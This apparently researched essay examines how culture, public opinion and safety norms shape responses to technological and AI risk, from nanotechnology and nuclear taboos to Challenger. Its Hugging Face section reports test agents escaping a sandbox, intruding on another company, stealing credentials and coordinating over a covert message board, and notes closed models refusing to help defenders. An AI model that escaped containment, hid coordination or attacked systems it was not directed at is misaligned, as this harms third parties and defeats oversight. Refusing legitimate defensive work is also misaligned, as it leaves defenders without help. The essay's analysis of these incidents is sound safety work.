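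In the survey, 81% of people who knew about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Support may not grow as more people learn about it, though, because those who already knew about it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, and learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that. Kahan and his colleagues suspected that individualistic values made people both more interested in new technology and less worried about risks in general.

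In December 2006, researchers asked 1,862 American adults about their values and placed them on two scales, individualist to communitarian and hierarchical to egalitarian. About 1,500 people read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

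| Average rating | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information barely changed the overall average but moved these two groups in opposite directions. An earlier version of *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, published in a journal in 2009, had already reached the main conclusion that balanced information can divide people along cultural lines.

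But the gap between the two groups changed by only 0.32 points on a scale three points wide. The 350 informed people were divided among four cultural types, with fewer than 90 in each on average, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm a predicted difference. The question also mixed facts with values. Two people can agree on what nanotechnology might do and still disagree about whether better medicines are worth the risk of hidden monitoring. So the experiment is good evidence that information may fail to produce agreement, but weaker evidence that people misjudge the facts.

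A government that wants support for precautions against AI therefore can't rely on explaining the danger. Kahan and colleagues thought division was avoidable, and suggested presenting information in ways that don't threaten anyone's values. People with very different values also have their own reasons to worry about AI.

### Whose judgment people trust

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, compared how institutions in the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. She argued that each country's public has its own expectations about how officials should establish and defend facts. Americans expect experts to argue with each other in public, often in court and with numbers. The British traditionally trusted experienced people with a record of public service, while Germans wanted committees that represented every important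 point of view and reached a consensus.

Embryo research shows how much these habits can matter. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilization, and in 1990 Parliament wrote that limit into law and created an authority to license the research. Germany criminalized research that destroys embryos the same year, partly because of the history of Nazi medicine. The US Congress later banned federal funding for such research but left privately funded laboratories largely free to do it.

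None of the three countries was the most cautious about every technology. American regulators mostly judged genetically modified crops by the finished product, under existing laws, and farmers planted them widely. Britain was relaxed about embryo research, but many British shoppers rejected genetically modified food in the late 1990s. Ministers had admitted in 1996, after years of reassurance, that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the admission damaged public trust in official experts.

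Jasanoff's account helps explain why evidence that satisfies one public may not satisfy another. But she studied only three countries and knew what each had decided before explaining it, so her comparison can't show how strongly a public's habits of judging evidence affect policy. It does suggest that an international AI agreement would be difficult because an inspector's report would have to convince people who disagree about what makes a report trustworthy.

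### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

The common description of Europe as cautious about risk and the United States as bold usually rests on a few famous cases, such as genetically modified food. Anyone can choose cases that support the conclusion they want.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues compared European and American rules on 100 randomly chosen risks. They collected 11,992 entries from published lists of risks, removed duplicates and entries outside their scope, and drew the 100 from the 2,878 risks that remained. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell.

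The average over the whole period was very close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990, but by 2004 it led by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Patterns for individual risks varied widely.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 |
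| Shift towards the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complicated | 12 |

The figure in the first row is somewhat inflated because the researchers found no information on 12 of those risks and counted them as ties. They also compared laws as written rather than as enforced, and gave every risk the same weight, so the average would be zero even if Europe were stricter on the five deadliest risks and the United States on five trivial ones.

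The political scientist David Vogel thinks Europe did overtake the United States in regulatory strictness. According to The Regulatory Review, American rules were usually stricter until about 1990, for example on pesticides, car emissions and chemicals that destroy ozone, and European rules have more often been stricter since. Scholars Strategy Network attributes the change partly to politics. American Republicans turned against new environmental laws, while Sweden, Finland and Austria, all environmentally minded, joined the European Union in 1995.

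Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that only 5 of the 100 risks showed a complete reversal of that kind. In their own case studies, Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, but the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, smoking, fine particles in the air and terrorism. They think particular crises and institutions explain these differences better than national character does.

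Vogel may be right about the most prominent risks, and Wiener and his colleagues about risks in general. Both reject the idea that a nation has a fixed attitude to risk, since that could not explain why its rules change over time or differ so much from one danger to another. Because there are only a few existential risks, a country's average strictness is a poor guide to how it will handle them, and one that regulates food additives carefully may still neglect engineered pathogens.

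### Strict and loose cultures in a pandemic

The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture tight if it has strong norms and punishes people who break them, and loose if it tolerates more deviation. *Quantitative relationships between national cultures and the increase in cases* describes how she and her colleagues built their index of tightness from a survey of nearly 7,000 people in 33 countries. They found that societies that had faced more natural or man-made threats tended to be tighter.

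Covid-19 seemed a good test of whether tight norms protect people, because slowing the virus required millions to change their behavior. A 2021 study of 57 countries by Gelfand and her colleagues, published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, found that countries with looser norms had more cases and deaths, even after allowing for differences such as wealth.

*Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, a later comparison of countries, found the same pattern in the period before vaccines. Looser countries also tested more, so they would have found more cases even if infections were equally common. Testing can't easily explain the difference in deaths, because death counts depend less on it. However, countries whose people say they dislike uncertainty had more cases and deaths, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that cautious cultures fared better.

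Japan's response to COVID-19 is an example of how much people can do without being forced. According to *Social Norms and Preventive Behaviors in Japan and Germany*, about 1.3% of Japan's population had had a recorded infection by the end of August 2021, compared with 5% in Germany, and a much smaller share had died. Japan did better despite having an older population and weaker legal restrictions. Norms probably helped, but Japan is also a group of islands, and many people there already wore masks when ill.

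Comparisons like these have other weaknesses. Neighboring countries often share a culture, a climate and a history of epidemics, so 57 countries provide far fewer than 57 independent observations. Several East Asian countries had prepared after the SARS outbreak of 2003, which may explain part of the apparent effect of norms. *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale* adds that epidemics may make a culture tighter, and that tight cultures tend to be more prejudiced against minorities and immigrants.

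Strong norms are most useful once the authorities have recognized a danger. Before that, they can discourage warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new illness. That was state censorship as much as culture. The authorities could correct their mistake later in the pandemic, but they may not get that chance with an existential risk, so strong norms that worked well in a pandemic may not work as well there.

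### Worry about AI and rules on AI

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew did not include China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

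Public worry about AI does not determine how strictly a country regulates it. People in South Korea and China are among the least worried, yet South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, and China makes companies register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. Americans are among the most worried, but the United States has no comparable federal law. The EU's AI Act applies equally in Italy, where people are worried, and in member countries where they are less worried.

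People may also be hopeful about AI because they expect their government to control it. In the Pew survey, 89% of Indians but 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI well. Surveys about "concern" cover everything from lost jobs to extinction, so a very worried country might still do nothing about existential risk.

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and stayed close to that for the next two years. Because this worry predates 2026, it is harder to tell how much difference a real warning made that year.

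### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse to help with hacking. It ran them in an isolated environment connected to the internet only through a proxy server that let them install software.

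The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get out. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes how they ran their own code on its systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved from one internal system to another. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They got parts of three datasets of solutions, but the solutions were for a different benchmark.

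Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and reported it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed the breaches its own models had caused during tests.

Investigators published more details in late August. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI found the agents had set up a covert message board to coordinate. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. OpenAI said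 it would train models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels.

### A warning or a security failure?

Many people saw the breach as a sign that companies could lose control of AI, but some security specialists thought it mostly showed poor engineering. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer points out that every supposedly isolated agent could reach the same component with network access. He says security engineers have had trouble with isolated environments for more than 30 years, so they now assume that something will eventually get out, and they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI hadn't done enough of this, even though it was testing models trained to find and exploit flaws.

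A ZDNET column reposted by SoylentNews agrees that people caused the breach. Researchers had set the agents to attempt attacks and could have foreseen some of what happened. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whose team helped develop ExploitGym, said its standard version includes proxies that restrict which outside services an agent can reach. The columnist thinks one reasonable precaution would have prevented the breach, and criticizes reports that implied ChatGPT attacked out of malice.

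These critics are right that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with known methods. The agents needed only a difficult task and a way out, not malice or a wish for freedom. But the breach is still relevant to catastrophic risk, because companies under pressure will make ordinary mistakes again, and the same mistake becomes more dangerous as models get better at exploiting it. Few flawed test environments would have mattered much when models couldn't find and exploit unknown flaws. The breach is weaker evidence that models want to escape human control, or that good containment would fail.

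The chip company Nvidia drew a third lesson, that open models can help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, leading closed models refused to help because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run a Chinese open model on its own computers. Nvidia and others then formed an alliance to promote open models for defense. Amodei replied that open models could help attackers more in some cases, and that testing before release should settle the question.

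Douglas and Wildavsky might have predicted this argument. People who favor free markets wanted more freedom for defenders, and people who distrust large companies saw another reason to restrain those companies. But Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so commercial interest explains the two companies' positions at least as well as culture does.

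### From calls to slow down to the White House accord

In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned in a post that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post went viral, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. A few days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called for "extreme caution" in another essay, and wrote that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

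The White House responded on September 29 with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

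Nobody can enforce the accord, though it leaves room for its measures to become law. Trump called it "morally binding". Asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the AI executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The same day, he ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

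The accord asks companies to do some useful things, and a board committee that hears from outside auditors could be harder for executives to ignore. But the accord doesn't limit what companies may build, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. Americans seemed to want more than that. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, cited by WPXI, 64% said AI was developing too fast.

### The November elections

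On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters in ten states also voted on local data center measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 measures and reports that voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other counts include a few more measures but also show that voters overwhelmingly favored new limits or requirements.

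Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centers. In Perry, 87% of voters approved restrictions, and in Sunbury 79% voted to ban large data centers, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Elsewhere, voters approved temporary stops, limits on electricity use and rules giving the public a say in approvals. The only exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings.

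In an August survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is a less sharp division than cultural cognition might lead one to expect. People with different values could object for different reasons. Someone who doesn't care about AI safety may still object to noise or a higher electricity bill.

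When the researchers asked opponents why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. The NBC question combined AI with data centers, so its 56% doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about dangerous AI. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters were also the ones who opposed data centers nearby.

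### What the breach changed

Much of the reaction had begun before July. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data center in November 2025. Gallup found in May 2026 that most Americans had concerns about data centers in their area. The first version of the FRONTIER Act dates from June, and California's safety law had been in force since January. The elections would probably have included many of the same disputes even without the Hugging Face breach.

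The breach had clearer effects on companies and on what lawmakers proposed. It led OpenAI to pause some training and helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act and bills to make companies liable when their agents hack someone. The White House accord includes a promise to keep AI systems from accessing other systems in unintended ways, which was probably a response to the summer's incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus, which will help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction.

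It's harder to say how much the breach changed public opinion. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask the same question shortly before and after July, and even then Anthropic's disclosures and the September warnings would complicate the comparison. Many people were already worried, and the breach probably gave them a concrete example of what they feared.

Ohio voters could act quickly partly because they had something specific to vote on. The campaign group Conserve Ohio helped more than a dozen communities write their measures, and nine communities used versions of its proposal to limit data centers to 25 megawatts. Towns could not vote on how OpenAI tests its models or who inspects them. Those rules had to come from Congress, but lawmakers still disagreed about what to require, and the president opposed binding rules.

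The local measures could still affect frontier AI. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the 100,000 chips that probably trained Astra would need 150 megawatts, six times the Ohio limit. But a company could build elsewhere or spread the work over several smaller sites, and most projects that already have permits will go ahead. The limits are therefore likely to change where companies train AI more than how safely they do it.

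## Norms, taboos and safety culture as preventive measures

Regulators and voters see only part of the work inside an AI company. Much of that work depends on what engineers and managers consider normal, and what they would be ashamed to do. A country's values change slowly, but people have sometimes deliberately changed what a profession or a group of governments will accept, as biologists did at Asilomar with recombinant DNA. Doing this before a catastrophe is harder, and most strong norms about dangerous technology developed after it had hurt people.

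### How a norm works

A norm is a shared standard of how people ought to behave. It works best when it is clear enough that everyone can recognize a violation. Anthropic's rule against using a new frontier model for capability research in its first 14 days is much clearer than "release models responsibly," which any company can claim to have done.

A norm also depends on people expecting disapproval from colleagues, customers or other governments if they break it. Disapproval deters them only if somebody would find out, so a norm is stronger when people would be ashamed to break it even in secret. Institutions have to keep repeating the norm through training, professional codes or regular meetings, or it may fade as the people who started it retire.

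A taboo is an especially strong norm. People who hold one don't weigh the pros and cons of breaking it, because they don't see breaking it as an option.

### The taboo on nuclear weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have fought and even lost wars against countries that had none. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a taboo on using the weapons first is part of the reason.

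Few American leaders expected a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that smaller nuclear weapons would inevitably come to be seen as conventional. About 86% of Americans surveyed soon after the Second World War approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Poison gas was a more hopeful precedent, since armies had used it widely in the First World War but hardly at all in the Second. American officials worried that people would compare nuclear weapons to gas, which seems to be why they played down reports of radiation sickness.

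Tannenwald describes four ways the taboo against using nuclear weapons developed. Campaigners pressed governments, and in 1950 about 500 million people signed a petition to ban the bomb. Governments also tried to discredit their rivals' weapons, and the Soviet Union promoted the petition partly for that reason while building its own arsenal. Some leaders held back for personal reasons. Truman halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, and in 1946 he gave control of the weapons to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces. Finally, each year without a nuclear attack made non-use seem more normal.

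The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is partly a product of diplomacy, not just of how much damage the weapons do. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least as many people as died immediately at Hiroshima. In 1948, a UN commission defined nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction". Diplomats kept raising the subject at UN meetings for decades, despite opposition from the United States, which wanted to remain free to use its weapons.

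The taboo against using nuclear weapons is good evidence that people can deliberately build a norm, even against the wishes of a very powerful country. But they built it after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Humanity survived those attacks and could learn from them.

Fear of retaliation also gives leaders a selfish reason for restraint, so the absence of nuclear war doesn't by itself show how much the taboo contributed. Tannenwald replies that a tentative taboo emerged before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate in the 1960s. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of this research, describes her main example, from the Korean War. Many of President Eisenhower's officials thought atomic weapons could stop the Chinese counteroffensive, but he worried about how people at home and abroad would react.

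### What Americans say they would accept

If Americans had a true taboo against using nuclear weapons, they should reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than a conventional one. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* with an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory building a nuclear bomb, varying how likely nuclear and conventional missiles were to destroy it. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Most people who opposed the nuclear strike seemed to worry mainly that other countries might later follow the American example.

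Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a dilemma like Truman's. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, as many as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but continuing the invasion would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead attack an Iranian city. Each group of respondents read about a different version of the attack on the city.

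| Attack offered instead of the invasion | Share who preferred the attack |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 48% |

The figures for 100,000 deaths come from the researchers' own summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and the last figure comes from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The first two attacks are equally deadly, so the 11-point difference in support estimates how much it mattered that the weapon was nuclear. Respondents were only weakly averse to nuclear weapons. Killing twenty times as many civilians lowered support by only eight more points. According to Stanford News (2017), 60% would have approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion, so some respondents would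 have approved of the attack without preferring it.

Answers to such surveys depend on what people have just read. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians, support for bombing the city fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells lowered support for nuclear strikes by describing the aftermath vividly. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports fourteen further surveys using versions of the Iran story, with projected American losses ranging from none to 40,000. It concludes that people have no general attitude to using nuclear weapons in war, and that their views depend heavily on the situation and the person. A norm that people apply only when reminded may fail in a crisis unless someone is there to remind the decision-makers.

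### Would leaders hold back?

Reid Pauly pointed out in a Belfer Center seminar, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, that survey respondents don't decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), he examined declassified records of Cold War wargames that included senior American officials. The officials decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

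Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found that American military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or thought about them more, answered more like the officers. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) found a similar gap between British members of parliament and ordinary citizens.

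This is more encouraging than the public surveys, but public opinion may still affect leaders. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) gave British members of parliament and American and British officials a story in which Iran's missiles and nerve agents kill at least 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 local civilians. Participants were more willing to support a nuclear response when told that 81% of the public favored one than when told that public support was low. In a second story, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, and public opinion had a clear effect only on the British officials. Other considerations may matter more after the first violation, so a norm is a poor last line of defense when one violation could be irreversible.

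New technology can also weaken the reasons for a norm. Goddard and Larkin note that if more precise nuclear weapons would kill fewer civilians, leaders who objected mainly to civilian deaths might become more willing to use them. An AI norm that prohibits only today's dangerous methods could fail in the same way when developers invent new ones.

### How pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

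The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and its staff remove names and other identifying details. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

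Experienced aviation staff read the reports and alert whoever can fix a hazard. For example, they might tell an airport that one of its runway signs is confusing. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a public database. The FAA and the airlines combine reports like these with flight recorder data to improve training, procedures and equipment.

The program has received more than two million reports, but reporting is voluntary, so they can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens. An increase in reports may even be a good sign if it means that people trust the system more. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and navigation have also improved, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement in safety is due to reporting.

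### How NASA got used to damage

NASA had plenty of information about faults in its space shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how the agency gradually came to accept one of them.

The space shuttle's two booster rockets had joints with pairs of rubber seals called O-rings. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but on the second flight, in 1981, it burned part of one. Engineers studied the damage, decided the seal had enough margin to hold, and accepted the risk. When the damage happened again, they had a precedent for accepting it. The problem got worse in 1985. After a very cold launch in January, engineers found soot from gas that had leaked past the first seal in a joint. On a flight that April, gas burned through the first seal in another joint and damaged the second seal.

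Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers came to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible had happened as a result. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so removing a few reckless people would not have solved the problem.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Thiokol's engineers later said they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, although NASA normally expected them to prove it safe. Booster O-rings had been damaged on all of the coldest earlier launches and only a few of the warmer ones, but nobody presented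 the whole record that way during the discussion.

The shuttle's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A shuttle with a 4% chance of destruction on each launch would survive 24 launches about 38% of the time.

Even a disaster may not permanently change an organization's culture. NASA reorganized its safety work after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had again come to accept the risk.

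### When near misses are the only evidence

Reporting works in aviation because small failures are frequent. People may also be able to learn about an existential risk from smaller failures that could lead to catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails independently one time in ten. In 1,000 dangerous situations, the first safeguard would fail about 100 times, the first two would both fail about 10 times, and the first three would all fail about once. The chance of a catastrophe across all 1,000 would be about 10%. Engineers could therefore learn a lot about the first two safeguards from near misses, probably before any catastrophe. They would learn almost nothing about the fourth, which would have been needed only about once, so they would have to test it deliberately.

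A near miss can also mislead people who treat it as a success. When a damaged seal held, NASA took this as a sign of safety rather than a warning. An organization can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which events will stop work. However, an AI that behaves well until it can take over would produce no near misses to learn from.

An organization can build some parts of a safety culture without frequent failures to learn from. Before the first accident, it can create a confidential reporting channel, give engineers the right to stop work, require whoever wants to proceed to show that doing so is safe, and rehearse emergencies. But without small failures, nobody can be sure that these practices work, and managers under pressure may gradually abandon them.

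### Speaking up inside AI companies

AI developers already have many small failures to learn from, including the Hugging Face breach. Companies and outside investigators have published accounts of some of the worst, so engineers elsewhere can look for the same weaknesses. But companies have good reasons to keep quiet about mistakes that harmed nobody, and the new reporting laws mainly cover serious incidents. NASA's reporting system is useful largely because pilots also report mistakes that did no harm.

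AI companies could send incident reports to a neutral body with no power to punish, which would remove names and trade secrets before sharing what it learned. Keeping companies anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because there are so few frontier companies that readers could often guess where an incident happened. The body would also have to stay separate from the regulator's investigations, so that a company couldn't escape the consequences of a serious breach by reporting it as an honest mistake.

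Employees also need protection when a company ignores their warnings. In 2024 journalists revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the threat after the story appeared. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating when employees responsible for managing serious safety risks report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. Laws like this make it safer for employees to give warnings, but they can't force managers to act on them.

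Companies can fall into NASA's habits too. If an agent escapes from a test without doing much harm, engineers may fix one weakness and carry on, and the next escape may seem routine. OpenAI stopped some of its work after the July and September incidents, so it had not simply accepted them. It would be a better sign if OpenAI still reacted as strongly to a tenth incident.

In July 2026, AI company employees tried to influence the industry with a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such letters can strengthen a norm because people who are privately worried often assume their colleagues are not. In September, Amodei called for pacing the frontier in almost the same words as the letter. The letter may have made it easier for him to do so, but the summer's breaches could also explain the timing.

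Researchers can express disapproval mildly by writing a letter, or more strongly by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did. A company would find it even harder to ignore a whole team refusing to work on a model that its members considered unsafe. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their disapproval has more force than most employees' would.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his theory of how good practice spreads the Race to the Top. If a safety practice attracts talented people, other companies have a reason to copy it, and he says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it can happen without anyone organizing it, and he says people underestimate it for the same reason.

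A company can more easily recover the cost of a practice by attracting researchers when the practice costs little. If a practice costs $20 million a year and attracts ten researchers, each worth $5 million a year more to the company than their pay, the company gains a net $30 million a year. A delay that cost $5 billion would have to attract 1,000 such researchers to pay for itself within a year.

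Mowshowitz also has doubts about relying on what recruits say they want. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them, and other companies may then misjudge what researchers want. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set its example. He thinks this encourages other companies to improve their safety practices, but also to race for superintelligence themselves. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But he says it works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could set its example from second place. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the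 rest of the industry would be unsafe even if it copied them.

Whether the strategy helps depends on the size of both effects. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its example makes the industry work more safely and cuts the risk by a fifth, the risk falls to 8%. But if its presence also speeds up the race enough to multiply the risk by 1.5, the risk rises to 12%, which is higher than it would be without the company. In this example, the strategy helps only if the faster race raises the risk by less than a quarter. Nobody has measured either effect, and the company making the judgment has a large financial interest in the answer.

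Mowshowitz's argument is strongest against being the first to make models more capable. It is weaker against publishing safety research or protecting employees who speak up, since a company can do both without speeding up the race much. A slower company could still influence other companies, though perhaps less.

### When obedience is expensive

A company might follow a norm in 95 cases out of 100 and still not take it very seriously, if the other five were the only cases in which compliance would have cost more than $1 billion. Its behavior when compliance is expensive is therefore much better evidence of its commitment than a long record of cheap compliance.

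Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has less choice than it appears to. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this or why he would then stop. The promise sets no clear line, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

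A better test would be a case in which the company had published a limit in advance, then finished a model that exceeded it while a rival was already selling a similar one. If the company held the model back for months, lost customers and left the limit unchanged, the norm would probably be part of the reason. Investigators would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a legal duty, fear of lawsuits, a shortage of chips or a model that wasn't ready.

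Much of the best evidence on nuclear restraint comes from what officials said in meetings and wargames that they expected to stay secret. Embedded evaluators could look for similar evidence in private records of the discussions before a release. If managers turned down a profitable release because they thought it would be wrong, or because they knew their engineers would refuse to take part, that would be much stronger evidence than a public promise.

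Investigators could also look at what happens to a company that breaks the norm. If researchers stopped applying to it and customers left, other companies would have reason to expect the same, but if it gained customers, they would learn that breaking the norm is profitable.

Anthropic's November delay comes close to such a test, but the company used the time for security work it also needed for business reasons. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic found serious problems in January and kept waiting while its rivals overtook it.
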